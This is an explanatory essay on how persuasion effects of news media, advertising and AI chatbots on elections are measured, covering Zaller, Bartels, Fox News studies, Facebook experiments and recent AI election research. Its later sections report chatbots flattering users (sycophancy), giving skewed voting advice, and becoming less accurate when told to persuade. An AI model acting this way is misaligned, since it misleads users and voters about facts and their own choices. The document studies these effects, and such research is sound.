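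*Two-sided information flows*, a chapter of Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), works out how competing messages would show up in opinion polls. The book describes three steps by which people form opinions. First, they receive some of the messages in circulation, and those who follow politics closely receive more. Second, they accept a message unless they notice that it conflicts with their values or their party, and noticing this also takes some knowledge of politics. Third, when a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

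When one message is publicized more than its rival, it reaches almost everyone who pays any attention, while the rival reaches mainly those who pay a lot. Zaller applied this to the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s most American leaders supported the war, and so did many liberals who paid moderate attention to politics. Liberals who paid close attention had also heard the war's early critics and were less supportive.

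The usual comparison between people who follow the news and people who don't can therefore miss a real effect. For example, a population might contain three groups of equal size. The first ignores politics and doesn't move. The second hears only the louder message and moves 6 points towards it. The third hears both messages, which cancel out. A researcher who compares the third group with the first will find no effect, even though average opinion across the population has moved by 2 points.

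In a 1996 chapter, "The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived", Zaller argued that large effects of this kind are common and that researchers miss them. His model explains how these effects could stay hidden, but researchers still have to find them, and the effects on votes may be smaller than those on opinions. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller kept the three-step model but decided that his book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. By then, the evidence that political leaders shape their supporters' opinions was stronger than ever. Gabriel Lenz had supplied some of the best of that evidence, but he also found that voters give these opinions little weight when they choose a candidate.

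Cancellation can't explain small effects in randomised experiments. In Coppock and colleagues' 2016 study, both groups were exposed to the same rival campaign, so comparing them removed its influence. A rival could still have made the extra advertisement less persuasive by answering it in advance. But Zaller's argument is mainly a reason to distrust evidence from stable polls and predictable elections.

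### Errors about who saw the news

Surveys can also miss media effects because people misreport their own exposure. Suppose 100 regular news viewers rate a candidate 4 points higher, on average, than 100 non-viewers do. If misreporting puts ten people from each group in the other, the measured gap falls to 3.2 points.

Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, corrected for such errors in a study of the 1980 contest between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Interviewers had asked 758 Americans the same questions in winter, June and September, so Bartels could estimate how much of the variation in their answers was real and how much was random error. About a quarter of the variation in reported television viewing was error, and so was roughly 40 per cent of the variation in most political opinions.

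The uncorrected figures generally understated the effects of news exposure, sometimes by as much as half. After the correction, people who watched the network news every evening differed from those who watched least by an average of 3 to 6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the kind of opinion. The effects of newspapers were about half as large.

The correction also made opinions look much more stable, because random errors in two interviews can look like a change of mind. Voters had seemed to acquire more than 80 per cent of their September information about the candidates and issues since February, but the corrected figure was little more than a third. Bartels inferred that the news must have been about three times as distinctive as the uncorrected figures implied, since it had produced the same change in voters who already knew far more.

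The individual estimates are imprecise, and more than half are smaller than their standard errors (a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate). News viewing also wasn't randomly assigned, and people who watched the news probably saw more debates and advertisements too. Bartels concludes that exposure "only occasionally produces strong, unidirectional opinion changes". His correction strengthens the survey evidence for media effects but doesn't affect experiments in which researchers control who watches.

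Bartels also found signs of cancellation. Watching the news lowered ratings of Carter's competence by 4.8 points between winter and June, then raised them by 4.2 points between June and September. Someone who compared only the first and last interviews would have found almost no effect. But neither figure is clearly different from zero, so this example is weak on its own. There is stronger evidence that watching the news lowered ratings of Reagan's competence between June and September, by 9.9 points, though he still won the election.

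Over a decade later, Bartels, in *Priming and Persuasion in Presidential Campaigns*, called cancellation "clearly an important part of the story" of why campaigns seem to have so little effect. Opposing American presidential campaigns have similar amounts of money and use similar methods, so their efforts should often cancel out. But cancellation can't explain why the polls sometimes swing widely during a campaign. In the summer of 1988, Michael Dukakis led George H. W. Bush by 17 points in one poll, but he lost by 8 in November. *Party Competition and Media Messages* examines that election.

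One explanation is that campaigns move voters towards the choice one would expect from the economy and their existing loyalties. Bartels cites Thomas Holbrook, who found that Bush began the summer of 1988 below his expected support and gained ground, then began the summer of 1992 above it and lost ground. If so, campaigns have real effects, but the candidates' skill matters less than the circumstances. This casts doubt on a consultant's claim to have won an election with one clever advertisement, but it doesn't show that a candidate could safely stop campaigning.

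### A strong argument against a weak one

In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to competing frames, meaning arguments that emphasise different aspects of an issue. They gave people various combinations of arguments about limiting urban growth and about allowing a hate group to hold a rally. They had tested beforehand which arguments people found strong. On urban growth, these included preserving open space, in favour of limits, and the economic cost, against them.

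Two strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled each other out. But a strong argument beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often. Sometimes a weak reply pushed people further towards the side it was meant to answer. Two campaigns with equal budgets may therefore have very unequal effects if only one has a good argument.

Timing also mattered in experiments published in 2010, in which Chong and Druckman presented opposing arguments in separate sessions. Many people then favoured whichever side they had heard last, although those who had formed a firm opinion at the start were more likely to keep it. So a reply that would have cancelled out an argument on the same day may outweigh it if it comes weeks later, when people have forgotten much of the original. A campaign that attacks just before an election can benefit in the same way, because its opponent has no time to answer.

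### If both sides use AI

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented human advocates. The size of that advantage would depend on what the rivals have. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the best chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by 22.4 percentage points, the worst by 18.8 and a campaign advertisement by 13.5. If the other side could argue equally well with the same tools, every voter heard both sides and the effects simply subtracted, having any good chatbot would matter more than having the best one. The campaign with the best chatbot would lead by 3.6 points against a rival with the worst chatbot, and by 8.9 points against a rival with only the advertisement.

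The subtraction is only an assumption, since participants in that comparison didn't talk to chatbots from both sides. It is also unlikely that every voter would hear from both. If half talked only to one side's chatbot and half only to the other's, average support might not change, but the country would be more divided.

Equal access to AI doesn't guarantee balance either, because a model that both campaigns rent may argue better for one of them.

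### Warnings and labels

People can also resist persuasion without hearing a rival message. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, preprint) tested a four-sentence warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. People then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The control groups had the same conversations without a warning.

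The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1 per cent (confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Adding to the warning which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general.

The estimate of one-half is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Measured in points, the average reduction was 2.06 and the average change without a warning was 8.42, which makes the reduction about a quarter. These averages weight the topics differently from the percentage calculation, so the two results needn't match, but the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on the method.

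The percentage could also be too low. The chatbots argued against people's original positions unless those were near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. So some of the change among people who saw no warning was probably not persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it. On the other hand, people who had just read a warning about manipulation might have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist, and reported less change than they felt.

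A label that only identifies the author seems to do much less. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. This may be because knowing that an AI wrote an argument gives readers no particular reason to think it is one-sided, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning does. However, the studies also differed in format, since Gallegos and colleagues used a written message and Orchinik and Rand used conversations.

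A warning that halved the effect of every chatbot would not change an evenly matched contest, but in an uneven one it would halve the stronger side's advantage without anyone having to write a rebuttal. A campaign has little reason to warn people about its own chatbot, so the warning would have to come from somebody else, perhaps long before the conversation. Orchinik and Rand tested a warning given immediately before the conversation. They also want to know whether people can be taught to resist manipulation without becoming equally resistant to accurate information.

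### What happens when participants talk

Conversation creates a different problem for experiments, because the control group may hear about the message from the treatment group.

Suppose researchers show a video to a random half of the adults in a town. The viewers move 4 points towards its position, then talk to the non-viewers, who move 1 point. The researchers will measure a difference of 3 points. If they multiply that by the half of the town that watched, they will conclude that average opinion moved by 1.5 points. It actually moved by 2.5, which is half of 4 plus half of 1.

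In most online experiments, the participants are strangers scattered across a country, so this kind of contact is rare. The researchers will correctly measure the 4-point effect on viewers but miss any effect on the viewers' friends and families, whom they don't survey. Researchers can detect both kinds of spillover by showing the video in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then surveying everybody, including people who never watched it.

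Surveys that compare news viewers with non-viewers have the same weakness. Bartels thought his own estimates probably understated the media's total impact considerably, because they made no allowance for people who heard the news second-hand.

Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain tested second-hand influence directly in an experiment published in 2018. Some people watched partisan television news. Others didn't watch it but joined a discussion with people who had. The discussion changed the non-viewers' opinions too, in some groups by at least as much as watching had changed the viewers'. An estimate of a partisan channel's influence based only on its audience could therefore be much too low.

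The result depended on whether the group came from one party or both. Members of the same party could reinforce what the programme had told them, while a mixed group was more likely to include someone who would dispute it. Rival messages can therefore cancel out within a single conversation. Because the researchers arranged the discussions, the experiment doesn't show how often viewers would raise the subject at home.

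### A voting message on Facebook

Robert Bond and colleagues measured spillover in ordinary life in an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American congressional elections. On election day, about 60 million users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a button to report that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

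The researchers matched some of these users to public voting records. The message without pictures had no detectable effect on turnout. The version with pictures produced an estimated 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends, so counting only the direct effect would miss more than four-fifths of the total.

The estimate of 280,000 is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Each close friend who received the message raised a user's chance of voting by only about 0.2 percentage points, and the researchers multiplied this effect by a huge number of friendships. A small error in the effect would therefore change the total a lot. But when they repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, turnout again rose among the close friends of people who had received the message, and the total effect on friends was again probably larger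 than the direct effect.

A message encouraging people to vote is also easy to spread. Almost everybody approves of voting, and nobody was running a rival campaign telling Facebook users to stay at home. A message about abortion or taxes would meet more resistance from friends.

### The spillover multiplier

Let k be the total change in other people that results when one person changes by 1 point. For example, if someone who moves by 1 point then moves four friends by 0.05 points each, k is 0.2. If those friends influence others in the same way, the next round adds 0.04 points, and so on:

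total effect = direct effect × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = direct effect × 1/(1 − k)

With k = 0.2, the multiplier is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a direct effect of 0.8 points on average opinion becomes 1 point. With k = 0.5, the effect doubles. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in practice the change would spread until no one was left to persuade. If friends push back against what they hear, k is negative and the total is smaller than the direct effect.

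The formula assumes that k stays the same in every round, but k will often fall. A person's friends tend to know each other, so later conversations may reach people who have already heard the argument. The effect may also fade before anyone passes it on. If two equal rival campaigns have the same multiplier, their effects still cancel. Spillover increases the net effect only when one side already has an advantage or when one side's supporters talk more.

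Bond and colleagues' result doesn't fit this formula. If 60,000 people who changed their behaviour had produced 280,000 further votes, k would be more than 4 and the effect should have kept growing. Many people who would have voted anyway probably also influenced their friends by pressing the button. A message can therefore spread through people it didn't change. An experiment would show no effect on them, even if they were responsible for most of the message's influence.

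### Whether spreading needs opinion leaders

The original two-step flow studies gave opinion leaders a central role, which suggests that a message must win over unusually influential people to spread widely. Watts and Peter Dodds tested this idea in 2007 with computer simulations of people influencing one another. In their main model, each person adopts a new opinion once a certain fraction of the people who influence them have adopted it. Someone influenced by ten people will change after one of them does if their threshold is 10 per cent, or after five do if it is 50 per cent.

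They started some cascades with highly influential people and others with average people. Influential people started larger cascades, but the difference was usually modest. How widely an opinion spread depended more on whether enough easily influenced people were connected to one another. Without them, even a well-connected person's opinion soon stopped spreading.

These results come from a model, and Watts and Dodds didn't claim that influential people never matter. The influential people in their model were better-connected members of the public, not television presenters with millions of viewers. But the simulations show that large cascades don't require opinion leaders. They also show why the average effect on individuals can't predict a cascade. A message that has the same effect on the first person may stop there in one population and spread through most of another.

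Large cascades seem to be unusual. In a 2012 study of several online networks, Sharad Goel, Watts and Daniel Goldstein found that the great majority of cascades ended within one step of the person who started them. It would therefore be a mistake to assume a large multiplier for most messages just because one is possible.

If opinion leaders mostly defend what their friends already think, as Klapper argued, k would be zero or negative. But the Facebook experiments and the discussions of partisan news show that people sometimes pass a message on. When they do, and nobody in the conversation argues the other side, the two-step flow can enlarge a small direct effect, although it was first presented as a reason to think the media were weak.

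## What studies of whole populations show

To estimate influence on a whole society from an experiment on individuals, researchers have to guess whether the effect carries over to real life, how long it lasts and how far it spreads to other people. They can avoid most of these guesses by comparing whole populations. If a television channel reaches some towns and not others, for reasons unrelated to politics, the towns without it show roughly how the others would have voted without it. This is called a natural experiment because circumstances such as a range of hills or a cable company's contract determine, almost at random, which towns get the channel.

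The towns may have voted differently all along, so researchers usually compare how much each group changed:

effect = change in towns that got the channel − change in towns that didn't

Suppose the Republican vote rises from 45 to 49 per cent in towns that get a new channel, and from 40 to 43.5 per cent in the others. The estimated effect of the channel is 4 − 3.5, or 0.5 percentage points. This estimate already reflects the fact that some viewers paid little attention or soon forgot what they saw, and it includes the effect on people who heard about the programmes from their neighbours. But it is correct only if the Republican vote would have risen by the same amount in both groups of towns without the channel.

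### Fox News in 2000

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, applied this method to Fox News, a conservative channel launched in October 1996. Cable companies had room for few channels and negotiated with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often got it years apart. By November 2000, about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in the study had it on cable. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in other towns in the same congressional district, and by 0.7 points more than in other towns in the same county.

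If the towns with Fox had been moving to the right anyway, the shift should have shown up before the channel existed. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no clear sign of this between 1988 and 1996, but they had data for fewer than half the towns in those years and could have missed a drift as large as the effect. A better check used towns that got Fox between 2000 and 2003. These towns showed no extra Republican gain in 2000, as we would expect if Fox caused the gain in the earlier towns.

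An earlier draft had found no effect. It counted small towns as heavily as large ones, included 546 towns with doubtful data and lacked four states. The later changes were reasonable, but the result depends on them, which is a weakness. The smaller estimate is also close to the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect about 0.7 times the width of its 95 per cent confidence interval. For this study, that is an effect of about 0.4 points.

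Fox reached about a third of Americans, so an effect of 0.55 points where it was available comes to 0.19 points nationally, or about 200,000 votes. In Florida, the same calculation gives 10,757 votes. George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. Even an effect of 0.12 points, the bottom of the lower confidence interval, would give more than 2,300 votes in Florida. Fox's effect was probably large enough to decide the election, but many other small influences could also have decided such a close one.

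An ordinary experiment would be very unlikely to find such an effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.55 points in an evenly split vote, researchers would need about 130,000 people in each group, unless they could use earlier answers to predict the vote.

### How a small effect can grow

By 2008, almost every cable company carried Fox, so there were hardly any towns without it left for comparison. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used Fox's channel number instead. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies often gave new channels whatever number was free. The numbers didn't follow local politics. They were unrelated to how counties had voted in 1996, and they didn't predict Fox viewing among satellite subscribers, whose channels were numbered differently.

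Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that this raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched more because of the lower number. Using a model of how people choose channels and change their political views, they also estimate that without Fox News, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008.

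The effect grew in the model because more people watched Fox and the channel became more conservative. The model also allows for people who watch conservative news to become more conservative and then want to watch more of it. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu explained that small differences in channel number cause small differences in viewing, but these imply a large effect when scaled up to Fox's whole audience.

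That scaling is the least certain step. Differences of a few minutes in viewing are good evidence about the effect of a few more minutes, but weaker evidence about a country without Fox, where another conservative channel might have taken its place. The estimate for 2008 is particularly hard to believe. John McCain won about 46 per cent of the vote that year, and the estimate implies that without Fox he would have won about 39 per cent, less than Walter Mondale got when he lost in a landslide in 1984. The evidence that Fox had some effect is much stronger than the evidence that the effect was 6 points.

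Fox could have little effect in a one-off test and still have a large one over several years. Watching every evening renews an effect that might otherwise fade within days. A comparison of towns also includes changes that no single programme can produce, such as growth in the audience. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign that the effect of getting Fox by 2000 had shrunk by 2004. But people in those towns could still watch it, so this doesn't show that the effect would have lasted without further viewing.

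### Independent television in Russia

The largest electoral effect among these studies comes from Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. The government controlled two of the three main national television channels, and both supported Unity, a party founded a few months earlier. The third, NTV, was privately owned and favoured the opposition. About three-quarters of Russians could receive it, and its coverage depended largely on old transmitters.

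Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without NTV's signal. They estimated that the channel lowered Unity's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. In survey data, people who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition than others who had stated the same voting intentions a month before the election.

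An effect of 8.9 points is very large for a party that won only about 23 per cent nationally. The difference from the Fox result fits Klapper's account of when media are powerful. Few Russians could have had a long-standing loyalty to a party only a few months old, and where NTV was missing, people heard mainly the government's side. American voters in 2000 were choosing between two old parties and had plenty of other news. DellaVigna and Kaplan also found that Fox had less effect in towns with more cable channels, with the effect shrinking by up to 0.19 points for every ten extra channels.

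### Advertising on either side of a border

Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti used the borders of American television markets to study advertising in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Broadcasters sell advertisements by market, and a market can include counties from more than one state. Similar voters in two neighbouring counties may therefore see very different numbers of advertisements, because the campaigns are targeting only one county's market.

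Their 2018 paper reports that the total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but that an advertising advantage of one standard deviation over the opponent widened a candidate's margin by about 0.5 percentage points. This is what one would expect if the campaigns' efforts mostly cancel out, and it is direct evidence for the cancellation that researchers could only guess at from panel studies.

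Records of individual voters suggested that the advertising worked mainly by changing who voted. This may partly explain why studies of attitudes and studies of election results give different impressions of advertising. DellaVigna and Kaplan also found signs that Fox brought conservative voters to the polls in Democratic areas, but this evidence was less consistent than the evidence on vote share.

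### Radio and the genocide in Rwanda

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill the Tutsi minority. In a 2014 paper, David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect by comparing villages that could receive its signal with nearby villages where hills blocked it. To measure participation, he counted the people in each village whom local courts later prosecuted for violence.

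He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the broadcasts, roughly 10 per cent of the total. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

Hills may also affect how easily militias can reach a village, so Yanagizawa-Drott took account of altitude, terrain and distance from roads and towns. These adjustments make a false result less likely but can't rule it out. The prosecutions are an imperfect measure because they depend on whom survivors and neighbours accused.

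In 2018 Gordon Danning challenged the study's use of signal coverage. A map shows where people could have received RTLM, not who listened, and he argued that researchers should check such maps against other evidence about what happened. Scott Straus had raised related doubts in 2007. He had interviewed more than 200 imprisoned perpetrators, and most said that other people had recruited them face to face. He concluded that radio influenced some of the violence but could not explain most of it.

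Straus's interviews are compatible with the estimate that RTLM caused 10 per cent of the violence, which leaves 90 per cent to other causes. They are also compatible with a large indirect effect, because a man recruited by his neighbour would name the neighbour even if the neighbour had been listening to RTLM, but they don't confirm either. The estimate is the best available measure of the station's influence, but it rests on one reconstruction of radio reception in a country at war.

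### Changing what individuals watch for weeks

Researchers can also test exposure that lasts much longer than a single message. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid a randomly chosen subset $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. The researchers used quizzes to check that these viewers had watched.

After a month, the CNN viewers knew more about subjects that Fox had covered less, such as the long-term effects of COVID-19. They were also about 13 percentage points less likely to believe that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden became president. So even committed viewers could change their minds when they watched different news. But most stopped watching CNN when the payments ended, and two months later the effects had largely faded.

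The changes in opinion presumably faded because these viewers had gone back to Fox, so the fading doesn't show that partisan news has little lasting influence. The experiment supports the idea that habitual viewing maintains opinions that would otherwise move. With 763 participants, it was too small to reliably detect an effect on votes as small as the half-point that Fox had in 2000, even with good information about people's earlier opinions.

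Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test with Meta's help, reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in some participants' feeds with other advertisements. The control group on Facebook saw an average of 132 political advertisements over that period, counting repeats.

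The researchers detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, participation, turnout or votes. Several of the estimates are precise, and they rule out changes of more than 0.024 standard deviations in how people felt about Trump and more than 0.043 in polarisation. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that hostility between supporters of the two parties has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the study can exclude an effect on polarisation as large as about two years of that growth. Six weeks of advertising could still have had a smaller effect that would matter if it accumulated over many elections.

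The evidence on votes is much less precise. Facebook users mostly saw advertisements from the party they already supported, so the researchers could estimate how many votes each party gained among its own supporters. They counted a new voter as one net vote and a voter who switched from the other party as two. The estimate was 2.0 net votes per 100 users, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. By the same rule of thumb, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 3 net votes per 100 users.

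A gain of 2 net votes per 100 users would be valuable to a campaign. At the prices Allcott and colleagues assumed, it would amount to about 14 net votes per $1,000 spent, compared with the 6 they derive from Spenkuch and Toniatti's results for television. The experiment doesn't show that the advertisements produced a gain, because the interval includes zero. But it doesn't contradict the television result, and the researchers say the advertisements could have been worth their cost.

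Earlier studies of online advertising were even less able to detect a realistic effect. The table shows what effects each study could have detected, calculated from standard errors that Allcott and colleagues collected.

| Election | Estimated net votes per 1,000 ad views | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 (Allcott and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.6 |
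| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 3.6 |
| Florida seats in the US House, 2018 | −0.38 | 22 |
| Mexican local elections, 2018 | 23.1 | 40 |

The advertisements in the Florida study would have had to produce 22 net votes per 1,000 views for the study to have a good chance of detecting an effect. At Facebook's price of about $25 per 1,000 views, that is little more than a dollar a vote. Nobody would expect advertising to be so effective, so the study's failure to find an effect is almost no evidence about whether there was one. The 2020 experiment, by contrast, could have detected an effect that some people had seriously predicted.

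### One person's feed and everyone's

An experiment that removes advertisements from one person's feed leaves them in everybody else's. Let Y(own, others) be the share of people who would vote for a candidate, where "own" is whether they see the advertisements themselves and "others" is whether the rest of the country does. The experiment measures:

Y(yes, yes) − Y(no, yes)

The influence of the advertisements on the country is:

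Y(yes, yes) − Y(no, no)

Suppose 50.5 per cent of people who see the advertisements vote for the candidate, compared with 50.3 per cent of people whose feeds have none. If nobody in the country saw the advertisements, 49.3 per cent would vote for the candidate. The experiment would find an effect of 0.2 points, however many people took part, while the effect on the country would be 1.2 points.

Fund-raising could produce such a gap. In Allcott and colleagues' control group, 46 per cent of the presidential advertisements users saw on Facebook asked for donations, and only 26 per cent tried to persuade. If the donations paid for television advertisements and canvassers, these would have reached people with and without Facebook advertisements, so comparing the two groups would have missed their effect. Allcott and colleagues found no detectable increase in donations from users, but they could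 rule out only an average increase above about $2.50 per person in official records. Across tens of millions of users, a much smaller average increase would still pay for a lot of television advertising.

The effect on the country could also be smaller than the effect on one person. If Meta banned political advertisements altogether, campaigns would spend the money elsewhere, perhaps just as effectively. They can't respond this way to an experiment that covers a tiny fraction of voters, because they don't notice it.

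The same team paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, they report that leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced net votes for Trump, but the evidence fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. They found no significant effect on polarisation. People who leave Facebook for six weeks still live among friends, journalists and politicians who use it, so this result can't show whether the country would be less polarised if Facebook had never existed.

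Comparisons of towns avoid only part of this problem. If Fox News persuaded Republican politicians to change their policies, or led other channels to cover different stories, voters in towns without Fox would also have felt the effect.

### AI in elections since 2024

In 2024, when about half the world's population had the chance to vote, there were no AI incidents on the scale of the serious election disruption that many people had predicted. One smaller incident came two days before the New Hampshire primary in January, when thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

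Observers from different institutions reached similar conclusions about that year. American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI was helping foreign governments produce propaganda faster but had not transformed their operations. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no clear evidence that AI had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. That figure excludes content they did not examine and content on other companies' platforms.

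Campaigns also used AI less than people had expected. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most American campaign teams used AI for routine jobs such as drafting emails. Few tried anything more ambitious, and many staff didn't know how to. That explains why AI had little chance to affect the 2024 elections, but it is a poor guide to later ones because staff can learn to use AI in other ways.

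Linzer and Harper (2025) agree in *Countdown to the Midterms* that AI didn't cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared in 2024, but they warn against mistaking this for stability. Two elections in October 2025 support their caution. One was Ireland's presidential election. Days before the vote, a fake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63 per cent of the vote, but it is unknown whether the video lost her any votes.

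The Dutch data protection authority tested how four chatbots advised voters before the parliamentary election. In 56 per cent of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's Freedom Party or the alliance of Labour and the Greens first, whatever preferences the test described. This is good evidence that the advice was skewed, but it doesn't show that the advice changed the result, because nobody knows how many people followed it or how they would have voted without it.

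Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by August 2026 millions of people were using chatbots to find and create information about elections.

None of this evidence measures AI's effect on votes. The observers counted fake videos and asked campaigns what they had done, but they had no voters or towns without AI to compare against. Sanderson writes in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that "we're still working in the dark". Nobody found an effect on the 2024 results, but no study had a design that could have found a small one.

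Such observers could have missed an effect like that of Fox News, which probably moved the national vote in 2000 by about 0.2 percentage points. Pre-election polls often miss the result by ten times as much, so comparing the polls with the result could not have revealed the effect, and analysts could easily have explained the election without it. DellaVigna and Kaplan found it only because thousands of towns had no access to the channel. The evidence from 2024 would look the same whether AI had an effect of that size or none at all. The record does make an effect of ten points in a well-polled national election unlikely, because it would have been hard to overlook.

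The American midterm elections take place on 3 November 2026, so as of early October there is no evidence about AI's effect on their results. It will also be hard to get afterwards, because the popular chatbots are available in every state, which leaves no comparison group like the towns without Fox. States and age groups differ in how much they use AI, but they also differ in politics, so comparing them would confuse AI's effect with those political differences.

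A campaign that uses its own chatbot could create the missing comparison. It could choose half of the precincts in its territory at random, invite only the voters there to talk to the chatbot, and compare the official results in the two halves. The campaign would need many precincts, since the Florida advertising study had 853 and could detect almost nothing.

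## What a claim of societal harm needs beyond a persuasion effect

If an experiment on precincts showed that a campaign's chatbot had changed votes, that would be evidence of aggregate influence, but not yet of harm. Campaigns exist to change votes, and some voters switch sides because they have learned something true.

For an effect on individuals to harm a society, four more things have to hold:

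1. The message moves people in a bad direction, for example towards a false belief or a choice that makes them or others worse off.
2. The outcome is worse than it would have been without the AI, when people might have heard something just as misleading.
3. The change in opinion feeds into a decision that matters.
4. Enough people change, or the decision is close enough, for the result to be different.

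The last condition applies to collective decisions such as elections. A message can also gravely harm one person without changing anything else.

### The same shift in two elections

Suppose an AI-written message falsely accuses a candidate for mayor of taking bribes. In a two-way race with a million voters, it leads 3,000 people to switch to her opponent, which lowers her share of the vote by 0.3 percentage points.

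| Her share without the message | Her share with the message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 53.0% | 52.7% | She wins either way |
| 50.2% | 49.9% | She loses because of the message |

Whoever sent the message may still have wronged the 3,000 people in the first race who voted on the basis of a lie, but that is a different complaint from saying that the message changed the election.

Whether AI decided the second race also depends on what the opponent would have done without it. If he would have printed the same lie on leaflets and lowered her share of the vote by 0.25 points, she would have lost anyway with 49.95 per cent. If the leaflets would have lowered it by only 0.1 points, she would have won with 50.1 per cent, so the AI's extra 0.2 points decided the race. If the accusation was true, the shift is hard to call a harm.

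Nobody knows the exact margin in advance. If her share without the message was equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 per cent, a loss of 0.3 points had a 3 per cent chance of turning a win into a defeat. That is a small risk in one city, but the same message in 100 such races would change about three results.

### Tappin's question: compared with what?

Tappin's essay on whether chatbots are harmful is mainly about the second condition. One of his examples is a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users or flatter them. People in the study talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel they had had. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they were in the right, and less inclined to apologise, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one.

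In one of the experiments, the researchers told the second chatbot to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable and immoral. Few people would otherwise have sought such advice, and they might instead have called a friend, who might have taken their side even more readily. The researchers also reported that chatbots affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists.

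A chatbot can look useful or harmful depending on what it is compared with. In research that Tappin describes, people who used ChatGPT to look into crime rates and vaccine safety ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, and about as well informed as people who searched the internet. Compared with material written by scientific experts, chatbots did as well or better in some studies and worse in others. Most of this research used models that are now old.

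The likely alternative to a chatbot in political persuasion is an advertisement, a leaflet or a canvasser, and political advertisements are often misleading too. So a chatbot that misleads voters may add little harm if it replaces an advertisement that would have misled them just as much.

Tappin accepts that it is hard to find out what chatbots replace. Digital records miss what people do offline, and surveys depend on memory. Widespread use also changes the alternatives, since the friend you would have called may now be talking to a chatbot instead. An experiment that takes the chatbot away from one person wouldn't measure that change, just as removing advertisements from one Facebook feed doesn't show what the country would be like without them.

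A campaign that lies to voters through a chatbot is still to blame for the lie, even if it would otherwise have used leaflets, and a regulator may reasonably want to punish it. But a claim about AI's effect on society needs a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, because that shows how much difference the AI made.

### People barely notice which claims are false

A persuasive chatbot is more likely to meet the first condition if its audience can't tell when it is wrong, and the evidence suggests that people mostly can't.

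In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check more than 466,000 chatbot claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

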